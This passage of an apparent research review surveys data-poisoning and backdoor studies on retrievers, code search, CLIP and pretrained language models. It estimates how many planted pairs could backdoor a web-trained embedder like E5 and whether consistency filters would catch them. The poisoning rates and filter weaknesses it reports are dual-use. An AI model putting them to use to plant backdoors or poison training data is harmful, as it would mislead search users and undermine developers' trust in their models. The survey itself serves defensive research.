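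The attack succeeded on a test query if any of the 10,000 altered passages appeared in the top five results. For queries with errors, the success rate ranged from 8.8% on the smallest dataset, with 1,100 training pairs, to 52.2% on the largest, with 70,100. For queries without errors, it was at most 1.5%. Normal accuracy, measured as the share of clean queries with a correct passage in the top five, changed by about one point or less.

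These rates are high for such a subtle trigger, but an attacker usually wants users to see one particular message, and here retrieving any of 10,000 passages counted as a success. The DPR results also don't include how often an unpoisoned model returns the altered passages for queries with errors. Long and colleagues report this rate for Contriever, another retriever, where poisoning raised it from 1.6% to 8.9%, so most of the effect there came from the poisoned training data. But Contriever also lost some normal performance, as the share of relevant passages in its top 100 fell from 81.5% to 76.9%.

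The success rate depended heavily on which wrong passages were used in training. Besides in-batch negatives, developers of retrievers often use hard negatives, which are wrong passages that resemble the right one. Long and colleagues found their hard negatives with a keyword search and compared several mixtures of negatives on WebQuestions, a dataset with about 2,400 training pairs.

| Negatives for each query | Success with errors in the query | Success without errors |
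|---|---|---|
| 127 in-batch | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| 127 in-batch, without the poisoned ones | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| 63 in-batch and 64 hard | 10.3% | 0.3% |
| 127 in-batch and 128 hard | 12.5% | 0.3% |
| 63 in-batch, without the poisoned ones, and 64 hard | 50.1% | 7.2% |
| 128 hard | 59.9% | 14.5% |

Long and colleagues attribute this to interference between poisoned pairs. When several share a batch, the loss pushes each poisoned query away from the other poisoned passages, which weakens the link between errors in queries and errors in passages. Hard negatives don't have this effect because they come almost entirely from clean text. In one comparison, removing the poisoned passages from the in-batch negatives raised the attack's success rate from 10.3% to 50.1%.

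Interference can't be the whole explanation, because removing the poisoned passages helped much less when there were no hard negatives, raising success only from 3.5% to 8.4%. Perhaps the model can reject a random passage from the batch so easily by its subject that it learns little about errors. A hard negative is about the same subject as the right passage, so in a poisoned pair, the errors are one of the few features that distinguish the right passage.

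Pre-training on web pairs mostly uses in-batch negatives, the setting in which this attack did worst. This is encouraging for developers, but pre-training batches are very different. With 20% of the data poisoned, a batch of 128 contains about 26 poisoned pairs. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, one of E5's batches of 32,768 would contain about three, which would hardly interfere with each other. A batch that large will also include passages that resemble the correct one by chance, and these may act as hard negatives.

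Fine-tuning could be more vulnerable because developers often add hard negatives then, and because some fine-tuning sets, such as Nomic Embed v1's, also contain forum text.

However, grammatical errors would probably make a poor trigger in a web-scale collection because forum users make them all the time. Some honest pairs have errors in both halves, so a model would learn the same link from them without an attacker. Other pairs match a careless question with a carefully written answer, and the model would learn the opposite from those. A few hundred planted pairs could hardly change an association that millions of honest pairs already affect. Long and colleagues did not test poisoning rates below 5%.

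### Code search

A code search engine takes a description in English and returns a matching function. Its developers can collect weakly supervised training pairs from public repositories on sites such as GitHub by pairing each function with the comment that describes it. Anyone can upload code, and the uploader usually writes both the function and the comment, just as a Reddit user writes both the title and the body of a post. Of the experiments described here, those on code search therefore have training data most like web-mined pairs.

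In *You See What I Want You to See*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained on 90% of the 457,461 Python functions with descriptions in CodeSearchNet, a public dataset. They added a marker, a few lines of code with no effect, to every training function whose description contained the common word "file". These functions made up 6.2% of the data. The researchers then put the marker into functions that ranked about halfway down the search results and measured how far they rose for queries containing "file". The attack needs both the word in the query and the marker in the code. Wan and colleagues suggest that strangers could easily plant such functions on GitHub, but they altered only a stored copy of the data.

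Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Backdooring Neural Code Search* with a smaller marker. They added text to the name of a function or variable and tailored that text to the word in the query. They tested CodeBERT, one of the three models in the earlier study, and CodeT5. Both had been pretrained on large amounts of code before the researchers fine-tuned them for search.

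The table gives results for "file" at a poisoning rate of 6.2%. A rank of 10% means 100th place in a list of 1,000. Search quality is the mean reciprocal rank, which would be 1 if the right function always came first.

| Study and model | Rank before | Rank after | Reached the top five | Search quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, BiRNN | 50.4% | 4.4% | 73.0% | 0.191, 0.164 |
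| Wan and colleagues, Transformer | 48.9% | 7.9% | 5.2% | 0.578, 0.577 |
| Wan and colleagues, CodeBERT | 43.8% | 29.1% | 0% | 0.929, 0.918 |
| Sun and colleagues, CodeBERT | 46.9% | 10.4% | 1.1% | 0.920, 0.916 |
| Sun and colleagues, CodeT5 | 45.3% | 10.2% | 0.1% | 0.935, 0.930 |

In the first study, the models that searched best were the hardest to manipulate. The attack was highly effective against the BiRNN, an older type of network that was already bad at code search. Wan and colleagues attribute CodeBERT's resistance to its earlier training on a large body of code. The second study shows that this resistance depended partly on the marker, since functions carrying a tailored marker rose much further in CodeBERT's results at the same poisoning rate. Pretraining may therefore not be enough to protect modern embedders, which also start from pretrained models.

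Even after a rise to 10%, most functions would still rank too low for users to see. Sun and colleagues therefore also tested functions that started in 11th place, just below the ten results that users typically see. After poisoning, 78.8% of them reached the top ten and 40.1% the top five. Reaching the top ten required a rise of only one place, and the paper doesn't report how many of the marked functions would have risen that far in an unpoisoned model.

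The model did not learn every link in the poisoned data. Sun and colleagues tried four markers unrelated to the word "file", and the marked functions stayed at an average rank of 44.9%. With two of the markers the functions rose to about 35%, with one they barely moved, and with one they fell to 62%. If text embedders are just as selective, an attacker couldn't assume that they will learn a link merely because thousands of pairs contain it.

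The results also vary for no obvious reason. For the query word "data", Wan and colleagues report that their attack on CodeBERT moved functions to an average of 13.8% of the way down the search results. Sun and colleagues ran the same attack with the same dataset, model and poisoning rate, and got 27.7%. Differences of ten points between settings may therefore mean little.

### What share of a word's pairs an outsider could write

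At the highest poisoning rates in both studies, every training function whose description contained the chosen word had the marker, so the training data had no clean examples of file-handling functions without it. An outsider could never achieve this, because other programmers also write functions that handle files.

The lowest setting, which is more realistic but still demanding, put the marker into a quarter of the functions described with "file", or 1.6% of the data. CodeSearchNet's training portion has about 25,500 functions with that word. An outsider who couldn't alter them would have to add about 8,500 new ones to supply a quarter of the total. In this setting, the tailored marker raised functions to 31.6% in CodeBERT's results, but none reached the top five.

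A rarer word would need fewer planted pairs. Sun and colleagues consider rare words unsuitable for their attack because too few existing descriptions contain one to supply the poisoned examples it needs. This limit applies to someone who alters existing pairs, but an outsider who writes new pairs can use any word. However, few users will ever search for a rare word.

The attacker also needs a marked function in the search index. This may be easier with code than with a company's private documents, since a public search engine could index the same repositories that supplied its training data. A single upload could then reach both the training data and the index. Wan and colleagues exclude private codebases from their attack for this reason.

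Both studies tried and failed to find the poisoned examples with standard statistical tests. Activation clustering, one of the two tests Sun and colleagues used, flagged a smaller share of the poisoned functions than of the clean ones in every trial. According to *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026), the statistical traces that many defences look for grow with the poisoning rate, so an attack with far fewer poisoned examples could be even harder to detect.

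### Attacks on pre-training

Long, Wan, Sun and their colleagues poisoned the data for a specific search task. Other researchers have planted backdoors during pre-training, an earlier stage, but gave the attacker more control. In *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models* (2023), the attacker designs the pre-training tasks and trains the model on clean and triggered code together. This is model poisoning, as are BadCSE and the retriever backdoor that Xu and colleagues tested in 2026.

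*Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!* describes an attack that poisons code encoders before the user fine-tunes them. Earlier attacks poisoned the fine-tuning data. The newer order is the one that matters for E5, since a developer would fine-tune a poisoned model on clean data. But code encoders such as CodeBERT get their general knowledge from large amounts of unlabeled code, whereas E5's pre-training depends on which texts a developer pairs.

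### The distance to a web-scale collection

| Experiment | Stage of training | Training examples | Poisoned share | What the attacker controls | Filter after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Apple of Sodom* | Contrastive training of BERT | 275,603 or 1 million | 10% in the main tests | Data, training code and model | None |
| Long and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 1,100 to 70,100 | 20% in the main tests | Part of the training text and of the index | None |
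| Wan and colleagues | Training from scratch, or fine-tuning for CodeBERT | About 412,000 | 1.3% to 6.2% | Part of the training code and of the index | None |
| Sun and colleagues | Fine-tuning | About 412,000 | 1.3% to 11.9% | Part of the training code and of the index | None |
| Hypothetical outsider and E5 | Pre-training, with fine-tuning afterwards | 270 million | 0.0001% with 270 planted pairs | Text on public sites | Consistency filter |

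Most of these differences made the attacks easier in the laboratory than they would be on the web. The researchers inserted their poison into finished datasets, so no filter could remove it before training. In the retrieval and code search experiments, the model also was not trained further on clean data that might have weakened the backdoor. Wan and colleagues trained the BiRNN and the Transformer for 40 passes over the data, while E5's pre-training used each pair an average of 2.4 times.

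An outsider would have some advantages too. Long and colleagues kept every question paired with its correct passage, and the code search studies kept every description with its own function, so the models had to learn the marker from pairs that already matched. Someone who writes both halves of a pair can link a rare word directly to a product. The model might learn such a link from fewer examples, though none of these experiments tested that without also giving the attacker control of training.

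The largest difference is in the poisoning rate. The lowest rate in the code search experiments, 1.3%, amounts to about 5,400 pairs in CodeSearchNet but would amount to 3.5 million in E5's collection, far more than any known campaign has planted on a website. If the effect depends on the share of poisoned pairs, an outsider would have little chance of poisoning a collection that large. If it depends on their number, a few thousand might be enough even in a much larger collection than CodeSearchNet. The simulated attack on LAION-400M, which used 1,000 altered pairs per target, suggests that the number matters, but it involved images. Long and colleagues' main tests are also consistent with this, since the share was 20% for all five datasets and the largest datasets had the highest success rates. But those datasets differ in their questions as well as their size, and none of these studies held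 the number of poisoned pairs fixed while adding clean ones.

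## Experiments on larger models and how many poisoned examples they need

Two groups of experiments used datasets closer in size to a web-scale collection, and some varied the clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. One group trained models to match images with captions, using the same kind of contrastive loss as E5. The other pretrained language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word).

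### Images and captions

Carlini and Terzis trained versions of CLIP on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned images from the web. They first tried to make the model assign one particular picture to a class of their choice, out of 1,000 classes. Three poisoned pairs, or 0.0001% of the data, were enough in 40% of trials. A backdoor, which has to work on any picture that carries the trigger, needed more poisoned pairs. With 300, or 0.01% of the data, it succeeded about half the time. The poisoned models were not measurably worse at classifying ordinary images.

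The backdoor was also visible in the vectors. Two unrelated images normally had a similarity of about 0.1, but this rose to 0.78 when both carried the checkerboard patch. The test images were new to the model, so at least for images, it had learned a rule about the patch and had not just memorized the 300 poisoned pictures. The damage depended on how the vectors were used. A model could misclassify patched images when it compared them with captions, yet classify them correctly through a small classifier trained on its vectors.

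CLIP and E5 use the same loss, so the same arithmetic applies to a poisoned pair in either. Other conditions favoured the attacker more in the image experiments. Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 passes over the data, so their model used 300 poisoned pairs about 9,000 times in total, whereas E5's training would have used them about 720 times. Their batches held 1,024 pairs, compared with 32,768 for E5. Unpoisoned photographs also never contain the patch, whereas even a rare word may appear in unpoisoned text.

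CLIP has separate networks for images and captions, so it can fit a poisoned pair harmlessly by changing the caption's vector and leaving the patched image's vector unchanged. Carlini and Terzis used varied captions to make this less likely. E5 has a single network for both halves of a pair, but it could also fit a planted pair by moving the passage's vector instead of the triggered query's.

Carlini and Terzis say they also attacked the caption network but give no figures. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) focused on the text. Its trigger was a word or sentence meant to make any search containing it return images of a class the attacker had chosen. The first result was what the attacker wanted in up to 98.68% of triggered searches. Attacks on a single picture succeeded up to 95.83% of the time. An attacker would want the same kind of search-query trigger in an embedder, though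 the search results here were images.

### Language models and later training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained language models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots, fine-tuning them on good answers and then training them to prefer the better of two answers. With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, three of four attacks still had a measurable effect after this clean training. One made the model write gibberish after a trigger, and another made it repeat its prompt. The third had no trigger and made the model favour one product or factual claim over another, much as an attacker might shift the embeddings of a topic. The fourth attack, which was meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests, failed.

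The gibberish attack was the most effective, working on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and it was the only one the researchers tried at lower rates. It clearly survived at a rate of 0.001%, or a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so we can't tell from these results whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, designed their experiments to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the smallest model got 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. Into each training set they put 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked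 a trigger to gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller models and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models in all. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Souly and colleagues didn't turn these 72 models into chatbots. They tested later training on a different backdoor, which made a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch from English to German. More pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly, while fine-tuning on German questions with English answers cut its success almost to zero. The fine-tuning was a severe test because its examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know of the backdoor would be unlikely to choose them.

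Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more complicated behaviour. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on clean data as agents that type commands into a computer. The trigger was supposed to make the agent run one particular command. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, or about 500,000 documents.

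The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt produced the command. After all the clean training, the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. The test prompts used file paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents, so this model too had learned a general rule.

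Much less of the behavior remained when the researchers used fewer poisoned documents. With the rare string and 2,500 documents (0.0005% of tokens), the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000 documents, it did so on 0.8%. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower rate with more documents to chance, since they trained only one model at each of these poisoning rates. Even 2,500 documents is ten times the number that Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish.

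The content of the documents also mattered. In the file-path attack, documents that described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose produced the 92.7% result, while the same amount of poison written as imitation conversations produced 3.2%. No single number of documents is therefore enough for every backdoor.

It is also unclear whether larger models are at greater risk. The file-path attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%, but Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted preference after fine-tuning.

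### Share or number

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, larger training sets offer no protection and give the attacker more places to put poisoned text.

Souly and colleagues have the best evidence that success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. In their smallest model, 100 poisoned documents failed at about 0.0014% of the tokens, while in their largest, 250 succeeded at a share nearly nine times smaller. The two studies of gibberish attacks also roughly agree when the poison is counted in tokens. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 168,000 poisoned tokens and worked with 420,000, while Zhang and colleagues' attack clearly worked with a million but not with 100,000.

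The models grew along with the data, and a larger model may learn more from each example, which could hide the effect of dilution. This matters for embedders because a developer might collect ten times as many pairs without making the model larger. Souly and colleagues partly addressed this problem by training their 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount of clean text. 250 poisoned documents still worked, but these tests covered only a fourfold range of clean text.

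Their fine-tuning experiments covered a wider range, from 1,000 to 100,000 training examples, while keeping the model the same. At every size, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German in more than 80% of triggered answers. They fitted a formula to the fine-tuning results in which the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely increases. They caution that other formulas might fit equally well.

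The evidence from contrastive training is weaker than it first appears. Carlini and Terzis cut their dataset to various sizes and measured how similar the patched images' vectors became. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs. With 75, it stayed strong in datasets of up to a million pairs but weakened at 2 and 3 million. They concluded that a dataset can grow without weakening the attack once it contains enough poisoned pairs.

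But a required minimum share of poisoned pairs would explain the results just as well. The backdoor was strong in every dataset with at least 0.0075% poison and weaker in the two with less than 0.004%. The results don't include a test with 300 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 10 million or more, which would distinguish the explanations.

Their attacks on single pictures don't clearly show whether success depends on the share of poisoned pairs or the number. On a second dataset, of 15 million images, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 40% for three pairs among 3 million. The share was the same in both datasets, so the success rates should have been equal if only the share mattered, and the larger dataset's rate should have been higher if only the number mattered. However, the datasets differed in more than size, and some of the gap may be chance because each result came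 from only 32 trained models. The simulated attack on LAION-400M supports the view that the number matters, but it also targeted single pictures.

Comparing the number of poisoned examples with the number of clean examples that contain the same trigger may reconcile these results. Souly and colleagues used triggers that ordinary text almost never contains, so adding clean text added almost no examples that contradicted the backdoor. If the trigger were an everyday word, clean examples containing it would multiply as the collection grew, and the attacker would have to add more poisoned examples to match, as in the *BFClass* experiments. If this pattern holds more widely, an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples when the trigger is rare, and on their share of the collection when it is common.

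None of the language model studies changed how common the trigger was while keeping everything else the same. Hu and colleagues had far more success with file paths than with a rare string, which seems to contradict the idea that rarer triggers work better. However, the paths were part of the user's request, while the rare string appeared in a block of text added to an unrelated task.

### What the figures would mean for 270 million pairs

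The two explanations lead to very different estimates for a collection like E5's.

| Experiment and result | Poison used | Equivalent in E5 if the share matters | Equivalent in E5 if the number matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis, one picture misread in 40% of trials | 3 pairs, 0.0001% | 270 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Carlini and Terzis, backdoor with about 50% success | 300 pairs, 0.01% | 27,000 pairs | 300 pairs |
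| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish after chatbot training | A million tokens, 0.001% | 2,700 pairs | Unclear, as the poison is measured in tokens |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish, smallest model | 250 documents, 0.0035% | 9,450 pairs | 250 pairs |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish, largest model | 250 documents, 0.00016% | About 430 pairs | 250 pairs |
| Hu and colleagues, command run on 10.5% of prompts after agent training | About 500,000 documents, 0.1% | 270,000 pairs | 500,000 pairs |
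| Hu and colleagues, command run on 1.4% of prompts after agent training | 2,500 documents, 0.0005% | 1,350 pairs | 2,500 pairs |

These figures count the pairs that remain after filtering. The shares for language models are shares of tokens, and treating them as shares of pairs is a further assumption.

In E5's collection, 250 pairs would be about one in a million, and a small group can post that many, as the Zurich team did with its Reddit comments. Planting 27,000 would take a campaign about 16 times as large as that team's, even if every comment became a pair and passed the filter.

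### Whether the results carry over to embedders

Language models and embedding models have similar training tasks. Both minimize the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct choice, which is one of the tokens in the vocabulary for a language model and one of the passages in the batch for an embedding model. In both cases, when the model gives the correct choice a low probability, the gradient on that choice's score is near its maximum. Few clean examples contain a rare trigger, so they do little to counteract the poisoned ones.

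A language model's vocabulary stays the same throughout training, while an embedder is trained against new wrong answers in every batch, sometimes including planted passages. The wrong answers also changed from batch to batch in the CLIP experiments, so in-batch negatives don't by themselves prevent a backdoor. Nobody seems to have tested whether this still holds with batches 32 times as large.

A document is harder to equate with a pair. Each of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents contained between 400 and 900 randomly chosen tokens after the trigger, and the model had to predict them one by one. The 250 documents therefore supplied more than 100,000 predictions. A pair supplies one comparison each time the model trains on it, so 250 pairs would supply about 600 comparisons during E5's training. If the effect of the poison depends on the number of predictions, 250 documents would have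 far more effect than 250 pairs.

The number of training steps that include poison may matter more, however. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples into each batch, the German backdoor needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model has to be trained on the poison in a certain number of separate steps. In E5's training, 250 planted pairs would usually appear one at a time, in about 600 different batches, while each of the 250 documents appeared only once in the language models' training. By this measure, the pairs would be more effective than the documents.

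The behaviours also differ in difficulty. Any nonsense counted as success in the gibberish attack, so the model didn't have to learn particular content. Ranking a chosen passage first may be more like learning a specific command, which took far more poison.

An embedder could fail in a simpler way by giving all triggered queries similar vectors regardless of their subject, as CLIP did with patched images. A few hundred poisoned pairs might be enough to spoil searches this way but too few to lift a chosen passage into the top ten.

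E5 is much smaller than the language models in these experiments, but its size probably wouldn't protect it. Its base version has 110 million parameters, and Carlini and Terzis consistently planted backdoors in an image model with 30 million. They succeeded only sometimes with 5 million parameters and never with one million.

Starting from BERT may not protect an embedding model either. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia after about a quarter, half and nearly all of its normal pretraining. With the learning rate held constant, the German backdoor worked after about four fully poisoned batches each time. In the code search experiments, however, CodeBERT's earlier training appeared to make it harder to manipulate.

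The effect of later training is the least certain part of the comparison. In Souly and colleagues' tests, the backdoor nearly disappeared when the new examples contradicted it. E5's fine-tuning data would be unlikely to contradict a link between a rare word and a product. Some of the backdoors planted by Zhang and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues survived training that did not target them. But that training taught models to hold conversations or use tools, whereas fine-tuning an embedder directly adjusts the similarities that a backdoor relies on.

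### A hypothesis and a way to test it

Given these results, a few hundred to a few thousand planted pairs could plausibly change where an embedder places triggered queries, even among 270 million pairs. This assumes that the planted pairs survive filtering and that honest writers almost never use the trigger. There is much less reason to expect the same if the trigger is a common word, or to expect so few pairs to bring a chosen passage into the top ten results.

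Researchers could test whether the number or the share of planted pairs matters by training the same embedder on 2.7 million, 27 million and 270 million pairs, with 250, 2,500 or 25,000 planted pairs inserted offline into separate copies of each collection. If the number matters, 250 planted pairs should have about the same effect in all three collections. If the share matters, 250 in the smallest collection should have the same effect as 2,500 in the middle one and 25,000 in the largest, because each is about 0.009% of the data.

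Every model would have to make the same number of passes over its data. If the researchers fixed the number of training steps instead, a planted pair in the smallest collection would appear 100 times as often during training as one in the largest, which would exaggerate the effect of dilution. They would also need to repeat the runs with a common word as the trigger, to test whether clean pairs that contain the word raise the number of poisoned pairs required.

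To measure the attack's success, researchers could record how high the chosen passage ranks in an index of several million passages, using triggered queries that were not in the training data. They would do this before and after fine-tuning, and compare the results with those of an embedder trained without poison. They could also measure how similar the triggered queries' vectors are to each other, since this could reveal a backdoor too weak to change the top ten results.

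Such a study would be expensive for a university group but much smaller than the one by Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 language models, some more than 100 times the size of E5's base version. Using only the two smaller collections would cost about a tenth as much as including the largest, and would show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters over a tenfold range of collection sizes.

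## Whether planted pairs survive filtering

Estimates of a few hundred or a few thousand planted pairs include only the pairs that reach training. Before training, developers discard much of the data they collect. They designed their filters to remove ordinary junk, such as error pages and comments unrelated to the post above them, but the filters may also remove some planted pairs.

### How E5's consistency filter works

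To filter their 1.3 billion raw pairs, Wang and colleagues first trained an embedding model on all of them, including the noisy ones. The model then ranked each pair's passage against one million random passages by similarity to the query, and the researchers kept a pair only if its passage came first or second. They chose this cut-off after inspecting pairs by hand, and roughly one pair in five passed.

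If someone had answered the question about Python and Apache with only "thanks", many random passages about web servers would have matched the question better, so the filter would have dropped the pair.

The method relies on neural networks' tendency to fit the correct examples in noisy data before memorizing the wrong ones. A mismatched pair should therefore rank low even though the model trained on it. Wang and colleagues mention that developers could repeat the process with a new model, but they ran it only once.

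The filter raised E5's average score on six retrieval datasets only from 50.0 to 51.6. The score on Natural Questions, a set of Google search questions, rose from 35.4 to 39.0, while the score for finding duplicate questions on Quora stayed at 85.7. With only a million training pairs, the filter raised the average more, from 34.9 to 40.7. These scores don't show whether the filter removes poisoned pairs, because they measure search quality, which 250 poisoned pairs would hardly change.

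### Other versions of the filter

For Nomic Embed v1, Nussbaum and colleagues also kept a pair only if its passage ranked in the top two among a million, but they used an existing model, gte-base, to rank the passages. They report that Jina AI's 2023 filter used a much smaller model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. When they tried that model themselves, it regularly discarded good pairs whose texts shared few words. *Jina Embeddings 2* (2023) describes the same kind of filtering, and Mohr and colleagues applied it to Jina's bilingual data.

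Other developers set a minimum similarity instead of a rank. In *Arctic-Embed*, Merrick, Xu and colleagues (2024) computed similarities from fastText word vectors, an older method that needs much less computation, and dropped pairs that scored below 0.3. They set the threshold low to remove only clearly unrelated pairs, such as those in which the crawler had saved a JavaScript error message instead of the page. With further filters for text quality and spam, they reduced about 2 billion documents to 308 million pairs.

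Nussbaum and colleagues also tried a similarity threshold but abandoned it. It discarded good search pairs with low similarity, and models trained on the remaining pairs were worse at retrieval. A threshold also ignores how well other passages match the query, so a pair with a similarity of 0.5 passes a threshold of 0.3 even if 10,000 random passages match better. A top-two rule would reject that pair.

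For multilingual data, Nussbaum and Duderstadt divided each language into segments of a million pairs and kept each pair whose passage ranked in the top two of its segment. *Arctic-Embed 2.0* (2024) describes a looser rule, which keeps a pair if its passage ranks in the top 20 among about 3 million. In *MOSAIC* (2025), Pavlova and Makhlouf used gte-base to filter pairs of titles and abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers, and kept about 20 million.

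| Collection | Model that judges the pairs | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | A model trained on the same 1.3 billion pairs | Top 2 among 1 million random passages | 270 million pairs left |
| GTE | None | None | All 788 million pairs kept |
| Nomic Embed v1 | gte-base | Top 2 among 1 million | 235 million of 470 million left |
| Arctic-Embed | fastText word vectors | Similarity of at least 0.3 | 308 million pairs left after all filters |
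| Arctic-Embed 2.0, languages other than English | Multilingual E5 small | Top 20 among about 3 million | No figure |
| Nomic Embed v2, languages other than English | Multilingual E5 small | Top 2 among 1 million | About 1.4 billion pairs left |

The filter's strictness depends as much on the size of the pool as on the cut-off. A top-two rule allows one better match in a pool of a million passages, while the rule in *Arctic-Embed 2.0* allows about six per million. For a language with only 20,000 pairs, a top-two rule would allow one better match in 20,000, which is 50 times as lenient, unless the developers adjusted the cut-off. Languages with little text might therefore get a weaker check as well as having fewer genuine pairs.

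### An accidental security check

The crudest planted pair joins a query containing the trigger to a passage on an unrelated subject. Training on such a pair would pull the two texts strongly together, but the passage would probably rank far below second place among a million, so the filter would remove the pair.

A planted pair that passes the filter can still affect the model. The filter uses a model already trained on web pairs, but E5's final training started again from BERT, which is poor at matching queries with passages. Early training would therefore also pull the texts in surviving pairs strongly together. The filter mainly removes pairs whose texts training would still pull strongly together at a late stage, when it no longer does so for most honest pairs.

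The filter also checks only whether two texts are related, not whether an answer is true, whether the writer had a motive, or whether hundreds of pairs share an odd feature. The poisoned pairs in the retrieval and code search experiments consisted of texts that already matched, so a consistency filter might have kept many of them.

The filter could also be weaker against deliberate poison than against random noise. Random mismatches have nothing in common, so a network must memorize each one separately, but planted pairs that share a trigger and a target reinforce each other, and a network might learn their common pattern earlier. E5's filter model was trained on the same collection it then filtered. If a campaign were large enough to change that model, the model would rank the planted passages highly and the filter would keep them. The filter would remove a smaller campaign's mismatched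 pairs as noise.

If every planted pair survived filtering while the rest of the collection shrank from 1.3 billion pairs to 270 million, the poisoning rate would rise almost fivefold. This increase would matter if an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned pairs rather than their number.

The conclusions above are inferences from how the filter works. Wang and colleagues tested it only on ordinary noise, and it is unclear whether anyone has published a test against deliberately planted pairs.

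### When the filter model learned from the same sources

Many filter models were trained on the same kinds of text that they later filter. For example, gte-base, which selected the pairs for Nomic Embed v1, was trained on GTE's unfiltered collection, much of which came from social media.

If someone had planted an association in GTE's training data, gte-base might have kept later pairs with the same association when filtering. But an attacker would have had to poison both collections, perhaps years apart, with the same trigger and target, and the first attack would have had to succeed. No known case comes close to meeting these conditions.

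A model trained earlier may even filter better than E5's own filter model. It wasn't trained on poison planted after its data was collected, so it can't have learned to accept that poison. This advantage disappears for old files that several developers share, because the earlier model may have been trained on the same pairs it filters.

Developers who use the same filter model will also tend to make the same mistakes. Nomic Embed v2 and Arctic-Embed 2.0 both used Multilingual E5 small to filter pairs, so a mismatched pair that it fails to remove could end up in both training sets if both teams collected it.

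### How many planted comments reach a language model's data

Graf and colleagues give the most detailed figures on how much planted text survives collection and filtering, though for language models. They estimate that 0.13% of the pages an attacker tries would put planted text in the final data. This figure multiplies the share of pages with comments (3.4%), the share of planted comments that survive conversion to plain text (71.9%) and the share of those that survive curation (5.5%). At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the final data, which was enough for a gibberish backdoor.

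The 5.5% is the share of pages left after three successive filters. Rules about length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses kept 28.8% of the pages. An English-language test kept 40.4% of those, and a text-quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder.

The planted comments seem to have had little effect on whether pages survived filtering. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% survived, which the researchers don't consider significantly different from the 5.5% for pages with planted comments. They also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but survival did not rise significantly. These filters evaluate whole pages, and the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so the rest of the page probably determined whether most pages survived.

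The 3.4% may be too high for an attacker without accounts. In a separate count, only 84,429 (23%) of 372,883 pages with comments accepted them from people who had not registered. If an attacker could use only those pages, the overall figure would fall to about 0.03%. Websites may also block automated posting in ways that aren't visible in a stored page. Graf and colleagues tested only the filters of Dolma 3, an open collection of training text for language models.

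They point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would be more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. But the comparison assumes an attacker who posts on every page with comments in the crawl.

Advertisements turned out not to be a useful way to plant text. The researchers found no text from advertisers in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages, because browsers load such ads only after opening the page. Even when they opened 10,000 pages in a real browser, none of the text they could extract came from an advertiser.

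### What the poison did to trained models

Graf and colleagues next pretrained five language models on Dolma 3 web text with poison mixed in after filtering. The poison had no trigger and consisted of short questions and answers that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the preferred name than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Clean models did so slightly more than half the time. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size, at two poisoning rates.

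| Parameters | After pretraining, 0.001% | After pretraining, 0.1% | After instruction tuning, 0.001% | After instruction tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

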